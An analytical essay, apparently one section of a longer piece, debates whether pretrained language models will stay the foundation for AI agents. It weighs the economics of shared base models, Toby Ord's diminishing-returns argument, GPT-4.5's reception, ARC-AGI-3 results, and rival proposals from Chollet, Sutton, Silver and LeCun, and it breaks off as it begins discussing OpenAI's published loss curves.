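Another argument for this view is that a base model is expensive to train but much cheaper to adapt, so it makes economic sense to build many agents on the same one. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes this sharing as built into the approach, since developers can justify the cost of a foundation model only by using it repeatedly.

Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that Microsoft pretrained its newer base model in 38 days on 16,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips, or 14.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $4 per hour, the run would cost $58 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. A company selling only one agent would have to recover all of that from it, whereas a thousand different agents sharing the base model would each have to recover $58,000, possibly less than the cost of adapting and testing each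 one.

This gives companies a reason to keep using general base models even if a specialized one would do a particular job slightly better. The strength of that reason depends on the price of pretraining. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company's largest run cost about $4 million and produced a model that predicts held-out text better than any openly available base model. If pretraining becomes that cheap, more companies could afford their own base models. But the largest developers might spend as much as before on a better shared model, and the argument would then still apply at the frontier.

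A shared base model also spreads mistakes, because every model adapted from it inherits its defects, as Bommasani and colleagues warned. If a base model tends to confuse "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", every coding agent built on it may make the same error in the online shop's delivery rule, and the shop can't avoid it by switching to another agent with the same base. *Picking on the Same Person* raises the possibility of unprecedented systemic failures if a whole field comes to depend on one or a few models.

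### Developers who are betting on it

Magic, a startup that builds coding models, believes that pretraining, RL on agent tasks and long contexts are enough to build superhuman coding agents and automate AI research.

Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the transcript of a June keynote, states that "intelligence is now a function of compute". The speaker said that the compute used to train frontier models had grown a trillionfold in 15 years, or about sixfold per year, and predicted another thousandfold increase in the next few years. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, a thousandfold increase would take a little over four years.

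Microsoft has acted on this view. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently* describes how the company built its own system for long RL runs and applied it to MAI-Base-2, which has three trillion parameters. The resulting model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a combined measure of reasoning. It is a good example of the approach the view recommends, which is to apply a lot of RL to a large pretrained base, but we can't tell from one model how much the base and the RL each contributed.

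Calling intelligence a function of compute goes further than the scaling laws, which predict only loss, and only for a given training recipe. Magic's strategy depends on the recipe mattering a great deal, because the company has far fewer chips than its largest competitors and hopes to make up for this with efficiency. Both companies could be right to bet on pretraining and still disagree about what improves it. Their spending shows that they believe the argument, but it isn't independent evidence that the argument is correct.

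### Whether a base model built for agents is still general-purpose

Developers increasingly choose pretraining data with agents in mind. Singh estimates that web text made up about 85% of the training mixture for GPT-3 in 2020, but only 15% for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which puts more emphasis on code, science and mathematics. GPT-3 had no dedicated code dataset. The two figures may be based on somewhat different definitions of web text, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but Singh describes a similar shift in other models. NVIDIA, for example, included questions, answers and conversations in Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data that developers would once have saved for fine-tuning.

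One technical reason for moving such material earlier is that a mixture-of-experts model has time to adapt if it is trained on some agent data from the beginning. In these models, parts of the network called experts specialize in different kinds of tokens as training goes on. If agent sessions first appear late, the model may send most of their tokens to a few experts and leave the others idle. Singh says this kind of imbalance appeared in MAI-Thinking-1 when the data changed.

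Singh concludes that the purpose of pretraining has changed. It used to give the model a broad representation of human knowledge, which post-training taught the model to express. Now it increasingly prepares the model for reasoning and agent work, so that RL has a good starting point. Despite the talk's title, Singh thinks developers still need a base model. But if they select its data for one family of uses, and even begin RL before pretraining ends, "general-purpose" starts to seem like the wrong description.

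People who hold the scaling view can reply that a smaller share of web text isn't necessarily a smaller amount. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its 85% share is roughly 255 billion tokens of general web text. If the 15% applies to the 30 trillion tokens behind MAI-Thinking-1, that model trained on 4.5 trillion tokens of general web text, almost 18 times as much, along with a great deal of code and science.

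Supporters of this view can also point out that a foundation model was never supposed to be equally good at everything. Bommasani and colleagues considered the name "general-purpose model" and rejected it because it doesn't make clear that the model is unfinished and needs adapting. Their criterion was whether developers could adapt one model to many tasks. A base model trained on a lot of code can meet that criterion if it is also a good starting point for agents that search company filings or answer customers.

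This reply works better for some models than for others. Magic measures its base models in 167 domains and gives low priority to some of them, including local news, sports and facts about notable people. That makes sense for a company that wants to automate programming and AI research. A developer who wanted an agent to help residents deal with their town council would start with a less suitable base model, although a search tool could supply some of the missing facts. Pretraining could remain the basis of agents but produce several specialized base models instead of a general one.

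Singh accepts that current recipes reflect what people now want from models, and says that a different use should lead to a different mixture. Developers can make some of that adjustment in mid-training, which is relatively cheap. But if a new use needs a large amount of knowledge that the developer left out of pretraining, the developer may have to repeat the most expensive stage, which would reduce the savings from sharing one base model.

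## The view that returns to pretraining are diminishing

The philosopher Toby Ord has made one of the most detailed cases that adding compute to pretraining helps less than it used to. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord expects companies to keep scaling pretraining but thinks compute scaling of all kinds will contribute about half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020.

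### Three questions about scaling

Ord thinks people confuse three questions: whether loss still follows the scaling laws, how fast developers increase pretraining compute, and how much practical benefit each tenfold increase brings. The scaling laws could hold perfectly even if compute grew more slowly and each tenfold increase brought less practical benefit.

Ord believes that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute is worth less than before, possibly because developers have already trained on all the books and can add only poorer text, such as Reddit comments. Ord also estimates that the pretraining compute of frontier models used to grow more than tenfold a year and now grows less than threefold. But Ord is neutral on whether the scaling laws will continue to hold and wouldn't be surprised if the curve had no kink.

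The estimate of compute growth can be consistent with Epoch AI's figure of fivefold a year, because that figure is for the models with the most training compute, which aren't always the best models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more, but didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies.

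xAI's Grok 4 is a similar case. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Ord infers that pretraining compute no longer determines who has the best model. But xAI's training recipe may have been worse than its competitors', in which case Grok 4 is weak evidence of what the same compute would do with a good recipe.

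Ord's claim covers only the gains from adding more chips. If researchers get a better model from the same chips, Ord counts that as progress from research, not scaling.

### Why the bill multiplies

Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) starts from the OpenAI scaling law, in which loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05. The compute needed therefore rises as the 20th power of the factor by which loss is reduced, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

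| Reduction in loss | Compute multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 |
| 10% | 8.2 |
| 20% | 87 |
| 50% | 1 million |

Each further reduction in loss of the same percentage multiplies the compute by the same factor. If a training run costs $100 million, a run with 10% lower loss would cost about $820 million, at constant prices and with the same recipe. A second 10% reduction would bring the cost to $6.8 billion, and a third to $56 billion.

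The GPT models fit this pattern. Ord gives their training compute as 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. In most fields, people would consider it a bad sign if they needed 70 times the resources to see a clear improvement.

The million-fold figure may make scaling look worse than it is, however. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ord describes it as the increase in compute needed to halve the remaining error. But part of that error is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove, and under the Chinchilla formula a hundredfold increase in compute halves the rest. Ord also points out that the Chinchilla curve flattens faster than a power law, which he takes as a sign of even poorer scaling. But a curve with a floor would flatten this way even if the reducible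 part kept shrinking at a steady rate.

Better training methods also offset some of the cost. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but objects that they lower only the constant in the scaling law, not its steepness. That fairly describes one year's progress, but if the improvements continue, two years of them reduce the compute needed by a factor of about nine, enough to lower the loss by another 10% without a bigger budget. So the cost argument is strong against relying on more chips alone, but much weaker when efficiency also improves steadily.

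### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever helped start the era of scaling at OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has yet to release a model. In a November 2025 interview (Patel, 2025), he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said AI was now returning to research, "just with big computers".

According to Sutskever, pretraining gave companies a low-risk way to spend money because they knew that more data and compute would produce a better model, whereas research offers no such assurance. But the supply of data is finite, and while Sutskever was certain that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, he doubted that it would transform everything. He also mentioned signs that Google had found a way to get more out of pretraining for its Gemini models.

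Many people took the interview as an announcement that scaling was over. Within days, Sutskever clarified on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing, as reported in The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

In July 2026, SSI made a deal with NVIDIA, which expects it to increase the startup's compute by an order of magnitude (NVIDIA, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) quotes Sutskever as saying, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". This fits Sutskever's earlier prediction of a search for something better to scale. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, Sutskever described the research as focusing on overlooked aspects of how the brain works. SSI had published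 no notable papers by then, so outsiders can't judge whether it has found a better method.

### What happened with GPT-4.5

The main evidence for diminishing returns is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released as a research preview on 27 February 2025. The model, code-named Orion, was OpenAI's largest up to then. Ord puts its training compute at about ten times that of GPT-4. Epoch AI thinks it was probably an attempt to build GPT-5, which many people had expected as early as November 2023.

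OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) presented the model as a test of scaling pretraining "without reasoning". GPT-4.5 answered immediately instead of first working through a problem at length. OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o, its previous general model, and o3-mini, a reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
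| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance software jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and human testers preferred its answers in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question. But o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 on mathematics and on fixing bugs, the kind of work developers most wanted agents to do.

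GPT-4.5 had a lukewarm reception. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote that "everything is a little bit better and it's awesome", but that the improvements were hard to point to, according to Dow Jones' *OpenAI unveils new ChatGPT 4.5 model* (2025). OpenAI wrote in its white paper that GPT-4.5 wasn't a "frontier model", as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) noted. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which would have been a disaster for the company. The press had been announcing the end of scaling since the previous autumn, and GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm those reports.

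GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run. On the day of the launch, OpenAI warned that it might not keep the model in its API, the service through which other companies build on its models. OpenAI announced in April that it would remove the model from the API, and did so in July, less than five months after the launch.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5, making it the first new GPT generation to use less than its predecessor. The estimate covers only the final training run, but OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

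Epoch's explanation is that post-training had begun to improve performance more per dollar than pretraining. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In late 2024 they learned to scale up the training of reasoning models, and tripling the small post-training budget became at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining budget. In Epoch's rough illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training could give similar performance on top of only $20 million of pretraining.

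OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch thinks it didn't because post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and because OpenAI needed training tasks that nobody had built yet. Anthropic's models also kept beating OpenAI's at coding, which put OpenAI under pressure to release something soon, so it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

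If Epoch is right, scaling post-training could not remain much cheaper than scaling pretraining. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a post-training budget that starts at 1% of the pretraining budget would equal it in eight months, and tripling either one would then cost about the same. Epoch therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs, and forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

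Ord and Epoch agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether the pause in scaling was a temporary result of cheaper options and scarce chips or a sign of lasting weakness. Some people argue that the pause isn't evidence of poor returns because it was caused by the high cost of serving large models. Ord replies that becoming too expensive to serve is one way returns diminish. Epoch doubts that this cost was decisive for GPT-5, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a cheaper one.

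### Was GPT-4.5 a fair test?

Defenders of pretraining object that critics compared GPT-4.5 with models trained differently. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 was trained with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human preferences, much as GPT-4o was, so it lacked the long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code that reasoning models get. GPT-4o is therefore a fairer comparison, and GPT-4.5 improved on it substantially. For example, its accuracy on competition mathematics was almost four times GPT-4o's.

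The most important comparison for agents would be between two reasoning models trained with the same RL, one built on GPT-4.5 and the other on a smaller base. OpenAI predicted at launch that models like GPT-4.5 would be a stronger foundation for "reasoning and tool-using agents", but it withdrew GPT-4.5 without releasing a reasoning version. The episode shows that RL was a cheaper way to improve performance in 2025, but not how much a bigger base model would have added after the same RL.

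GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as its predecessor, whereas earlier GPT generations used roughly 100 times as much as theirs. OpenAI's scaling law predicts that a tenfold increase cuts the loss by 11% and a hundredfold increase by 21%, so people who expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were expecting too much. Ord claims that each tenfold increase is worth less than before, and to test this we would need to know how much a tenfold increase was worth in the past. A tenfold increase is half a generation's compute on a logarithmic scale, so if it produced half a generation's improvement, returns would not have declined.

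There is also no reason to expect usefulness to be proportional to loss. In the earlier example of a task with 40 choices in a row, a small improvement in each choice made success many times more likely. Ord accepts the general point. Forethought concedes that financial returns might grow much faster than technical measures of quality, and that a model that could replace a lot of human labour would justify enormous costs.

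Ord is sceptical of OpenAI's evidence for this, a pair of graphs in which its compute and revenue both triple each year. Under OpenAI's own scaling law, tripling the compute lowers the loss by only about 5%. Ord finds it implausible that such small reductions would triple revenue so regularly, even as the company moved from scaling pretraining to scaling RL. In Tremlett and Ord, he suggests that the causation may run the other way, with growing revenue paying for more compute. This weakens the graphs as evidence about the value of scaling, but doesn't settle how valuable a lower loss is.

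### What the view predicted for 2026

In February 2026, Ord expected "a bit of slowdown" that year, though not necessarily much, and appreciable slowing only from 2027. RL could still grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and GPT-4.5 had shown that companies could afford another tenfold increase after that. Ord also wouldn't have been surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising, partly because developers would pay for agents to work longer on each task. Another good year on benchmarks would therefore be compatible with this view, even though Ord's calculations suggest that RL scales poorly.

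Supporters of scaling expected a pause followed by a recovery. According to Transformer, Josh You didn't expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times GPT-4's training compute, before 2027. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* puts the next step in scaling between late 2026 and early 2027, when companies will have the hardware to serve larger models efficiently. Both sides expected much larger pretraining runs to have most of their effect after 2026.

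The rapid fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 is therefore weaker evidence against Ord than it looks. It counts against the idea that pretraining has stopped yielding gains, but Ord never said that it had. If the fall came from better recipes, Ord would credit the researchers, not the extra chips. Clearer evidence against Ord would be a much better agent built on a base model that used about ten times the compute of its predecessor, with a similar recipe and similar RL.

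Ord also expected benchmarks to overstate progress, because RL works best on tasks that can be checked automatically and companies concentrate on the tasks they care about most. If he is right, agents should have improved more in 2026 at fixing bugs that a test suite can catch than at work that is hard to check, such as deciding whether an unusual customer deserves a refund.

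## The view that agents need a different basis

Ord expects benchmarks to overstate progress partly because companies concentrate their training on the tasks they care about. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, has built a theory of intelligence around a similar worry. Richard Sutton and David Silver, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, think a model that imitates text has no goal and doesn't learn from the results of its own actions. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks predicting text can't teach a system enough about the physical world to plan in it. All of them doubt that a better text predictor is the right foundation for an agent, but they propose different replacements.

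### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A system can become good at a task by learning quickly or by training on a vast number of examples, and it may reach the same score either way. A test of intelligence therefore has to use tasks the system couldn't have practised and measure how much experience the system needs.

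Chollet's first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper on their successor, explains how a developer could get a high score by spending money on training. The developer has a model invent more puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then trains it on the successful reasoning and repeats the process, perhaps for millions of puzzles.

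The foundation believes something like this has happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched the numbers in a grid to the colours ARC uses for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

The foundation claims more broadly that reasoning models can automate any field in which the base model has enough knowledge and software can check the answers exactly. It finds the need for knowledge strange, because people can reason well about things they know little about. If the claim is right, better base models help agents, but developers have to pay for data and automatic checks for each field.

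### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. No instructions explain what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge is little help. They are also turn-based, so quick reactions don't matter.

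Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation keeps it only if at least two of them finish every level on their first encounter. The official scores come from hidden games, which are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

The score for a level depends on the number of actions the agent takes (*a*) compared with a human baseline (*h*), roughly the median for the people who completed the level:

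score = (h/a)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero. An agent that finished every level but always used 19% more actions than the baseline would score about 71%, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that an agent solved 70% of the games.

### From under 1% to 100%

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Much larger gains followed in the autumn, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

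| Model | When | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long.

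OpenAI had shown how much this matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the earliest moves. When OpenAI fixed both problems, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens.

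The headline of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) overstates the harness's role, however. The adapted setup contains no hints about the games. GPT-5.6 Sol also had its reasoning preserved but scored 38.3% on the easier public games, whereas GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on hidden ones. The software wasn't identical, but most of that difference probably comes from the model. The standard setup is useful for comparing companies, but the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move.

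In the foundation's early tests, however, a harness that people wrote for particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

The autumn results refute the idea that agents built on language models can't learn unfamiliar rules as efficiently as people. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. According to The Decoder, Chollet had said that a true artificial general intelligence would eventually solve ARC-AGI-3, because ordinary people can. That doesn't mean any system that solves the games is generally intelligent. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but expects plenty of trouble on open-ended real-world tasks.

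Chollet's argument about experience also still holds, because the score counts only the actions an agent takes inside a game, not the model's earlier training. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games. Astra is unlikely to have memorized the test games, since they are hidden, but it could still have had a lot of relevant practice.

Chollet's foundation lists data, time, compute and risk as resources that an intelligent system should save, but it measures only actions, so it doesn't count thinking either. GPT-6 Astra cost $18,817 to run at its best setting on the 55 hidden games, or about $340 per game, while most of the games take a person a few minutes.

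The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It will test what the organizers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas.

### Small systems that need little data

Some researchers have used the older ARC puzzles to find out how little training a system needs. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1, close to the 41.8% that *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports for OpenAI's o4-mini, although the two systems solved different sets of puzzles.

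In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger replace neural networks with a program that searches for the shortest set of rules that reproduces a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, higher than either system alone. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69%.

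These results support Chollet's claim that the puzzles require far less data than a language model is trained on. But language models still do much better. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on an open-weight language model, that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 while running offline on four modest chips. A developer could also give the same language model a software bug to fix, whereas Vakde's network can only solve ARC puzzles. Case and Danger would like to keep neural networks but have language models make more use of explicit rules.

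### Goals and experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that a system that imitates people can't get far beyond what people already know, and that the supply of good human data is running out. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience. Such an agent would act in a real environment for months or years, and its reward would come from what happens there. A health assistant, for example, could learn from changes in a user's sleep and heart rate, whereas today's models learn from a rater's opinion of the advice.

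Sutton made a sharper version of the argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that predicting the next token isn't a real goal because the prediction doesn't change anything in the world. Training teaches the model what a person would say, but not what would happen if the model acted on it. For example, a base model trained on a million bug fixes can predict what programmers write after they change a line of code, but it hasn't learned from changing code itself and running the tests.

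That fairly describes a base model, but not an agent after RL, which has attempted many such tasks and received a reward when the tests passed. Silver and Sutton's leading example, AlphaProof, also combines the two kinds of learning. DeepMind built this mathematics system on a pretrained language model. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated 100 million more through RL. Experience can thus become the larger part of an agent's training without replacing the base model, which gives RL some successes to reinforce.

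The supposed ceiling on imitation is also hard to observe in current systems. In 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, so a model that began with human text can help produce mathematics that no person had written down. But Claude has also had extensive RL training, and Silver and Sutton could reasonably attribute its contribution to that. The proof is stronger evidence against the need for a different starting point than against the value of experience.

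In *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, Adshead (2026) calls Silver's new company "anti-LLM" and describes its plan to build "superlearners" with RL. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company is worth $5 billion and hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

The best evidence for that plan is still AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games. Chess has exact rules, a clear winner, and a simulator that can play millions of games overnight. Customer service has none of these, so a company that wants to train an agent for it from scratch would need either a realistic simulation of customers or many real customers willing to tolerate its mistakes.

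### Learning after deployment

A related objection is that models stop learning when developers release them. If an agent spends a morning discovering that a test suite fails unless the database is empty, its parameters do not change.

Sutton regards this as a basic defect. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that "all learning is continual" and estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent has learned is therefore only an approximation that it has to keep correcting. For the same reason, they consider training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

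Developers can't just leave training on, because a neural network that learns something new tends to lose some of what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Similarly, mid-training NVIDIA's Nemotron on software tasks more than halved its score on very long contexts. Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on thousands of image-recognition tasks in a row. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers.

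Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a few of the network's little-used units so that some units are always fresh, and this kept the network able to learn. Sutton believes the ideas behind it can also solve catastrophic forgetting, but that is a separate problem, and learning thousands of small image tasks is very different from running a trillion-parameter agent. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left the company Keen to pursue the idea. At the new company, Oak Lab, Sutton and Javed aim to build a trillion-parameter system that learns continuously on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

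The alternative is to let an agent learn without changing its parameters. Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 agent tries a few moves at a time and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas, and reusable scripts in files. When its context fills up, a fresh context can start from those files. The agent scored 75.56% without any training on the test games. This result and the gain OpenAI got from preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning show that an agent with fixed parameters can learn a good deal during a task if its harness gives it a memory.

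ARC-AGI-3 tests this only within a single game, though, and Frieder's run lasted nine hours, while an employee learns for years. Suppose the shop's agent writes down 500 lessons of 200 tokens each. It must then either read 100,000 tokens before every task or guess which lessons it will need. Some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are also hard to write down. So the results weaken the claim that agents can't learn after deployment, but they don't show that notes can replace the gradual improvement Sutton has in mind.

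### LeCun's world models

LeCun argues that an agent can't plan without a world model, which predicts what each possible action would lead to. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a survey of the field, quotes him as saying he can't imagine a true agent that can't foresee the consequences of its own actions. He also argues that text can't supply such a model, because it leaves out most of what people learn by watching and touching things.

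Some evidence supports this view. 蒋 describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes between two points but did badly when it had to make a detour, which suggests that it had learned typical sequences of turns without forming an accurate map.

LeCun hasn't softened his argument. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that in July he called large language models a dead end. In September, he told a computer-vision conference that language and tokens alone would never get AI into the physical world, and that predicting pixels was also the wrong problem (雷峰网, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*).

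The objection to pixels explains the design LeCun prefers, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Suppose a robot's arm knocks a glass off a table. A model that has to predict the next video frames pixel by pixel must say where every splinter will land, which nobody can know. A JEPA predicts a summary of the scene instead. An encoder, *E*, turns each video frame into a list of numbers. A predictor, *P*, takes the numbers for the current frame, *x*, together with the robot's action, *a*, and estimates the numbers for the next frame, *y*. Training reduces the error

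‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Because the encoder learns along with the predictor, it can leave out unpredictable details, such as the splinters, and keep the fact that the glass is broken. It could also give every frame the same numbers, which would make prediction perfect but useless. Designers add a rule to prevent this, such as a penalty when the numbers vary too little between frames.

To plan, the robot tries many action sequences in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the encoding of its goal.

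The clearest published demonstration is *V-JEPA 2* (2025), by Assran and colleagues at Meta. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Given only a picture of the desired result, the system could pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is quite a modest skill, but it took little robot data to learn. The million hours of video show that LeCun's alternative still relies on large-scale pretraining, although he disagrees about what the model should predict.

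LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to develop the approach. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May supported JEPA's training target but found that current models are still brittle. In 蒋's survey, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that "world model" has come to stand for everything current AI lacks. Researchers haven't agreed on what such a model should contain, or shown that having one would produce general intelligence.

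### Language models in games and robots

Language models have also started building world models. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra described the unfamiliar games as compact sets of logical rules, in a shorthand it had invented, and used them to plan its moves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues made this procedure explicit with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the harness scored 99% on the public games without changing the models' parameters.

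So training on tokens can produce a system that predicts the consequences of its actions and plans with those predictions. Marcus, who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, considers Astra's behaviour a vindication but says the key question is how robust it is. An ARC-AGI-3 game is easy to write down as a list of rules, because it has only a few thousand cells and nothing changes until the player acts. There is no such list for a shirt that a robot is trying to fold.

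Robots provide a more direct test of LeCun's argument. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained its general-purpose Gemini 2.0 model further on robot actions, much as developers train a base model further to make a coding agent. After extra training on particular tasks, the model could control a two-armed robot to fold an origami fox and pack a lunch box. For some shorter tasks, about 100 demonstrations were enough.

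Pretraining that includes a lot of text can evidently be part of the basis for a capable robot. But Gemini also learned from images and video, so the result doesn't refute LeCun's claim that text alone is not enough.

The demonstrations also don't show whether a JEPA could learn the same jobs from less data. To settle that, researchers would have to give both kinds of robot the same number of hours of practice and then test them on the same unfamiliar tasks.

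## What the loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic show

Developers still build almost all agents on models trained to predict text, so much of agents' progress depends on whether those models are getting better at prediction. Until late 2026, outsiders had to guess this from finished products, whose performance also depends on reinforcement learning and the harness. Then OpenAI and Anthropic published their base models' losses within two weeks of each other.

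### OpenAI's 13 models

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each on the same sample of its own codebase, which it keeps out of the training data. Private code makes a good test because public tests tend to appear on web pages that later models train on, and a model can get a low loss on text it has memorized without getting better at predicting other text. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, OpenAI had already used its internal code this way for GPT-4.5.

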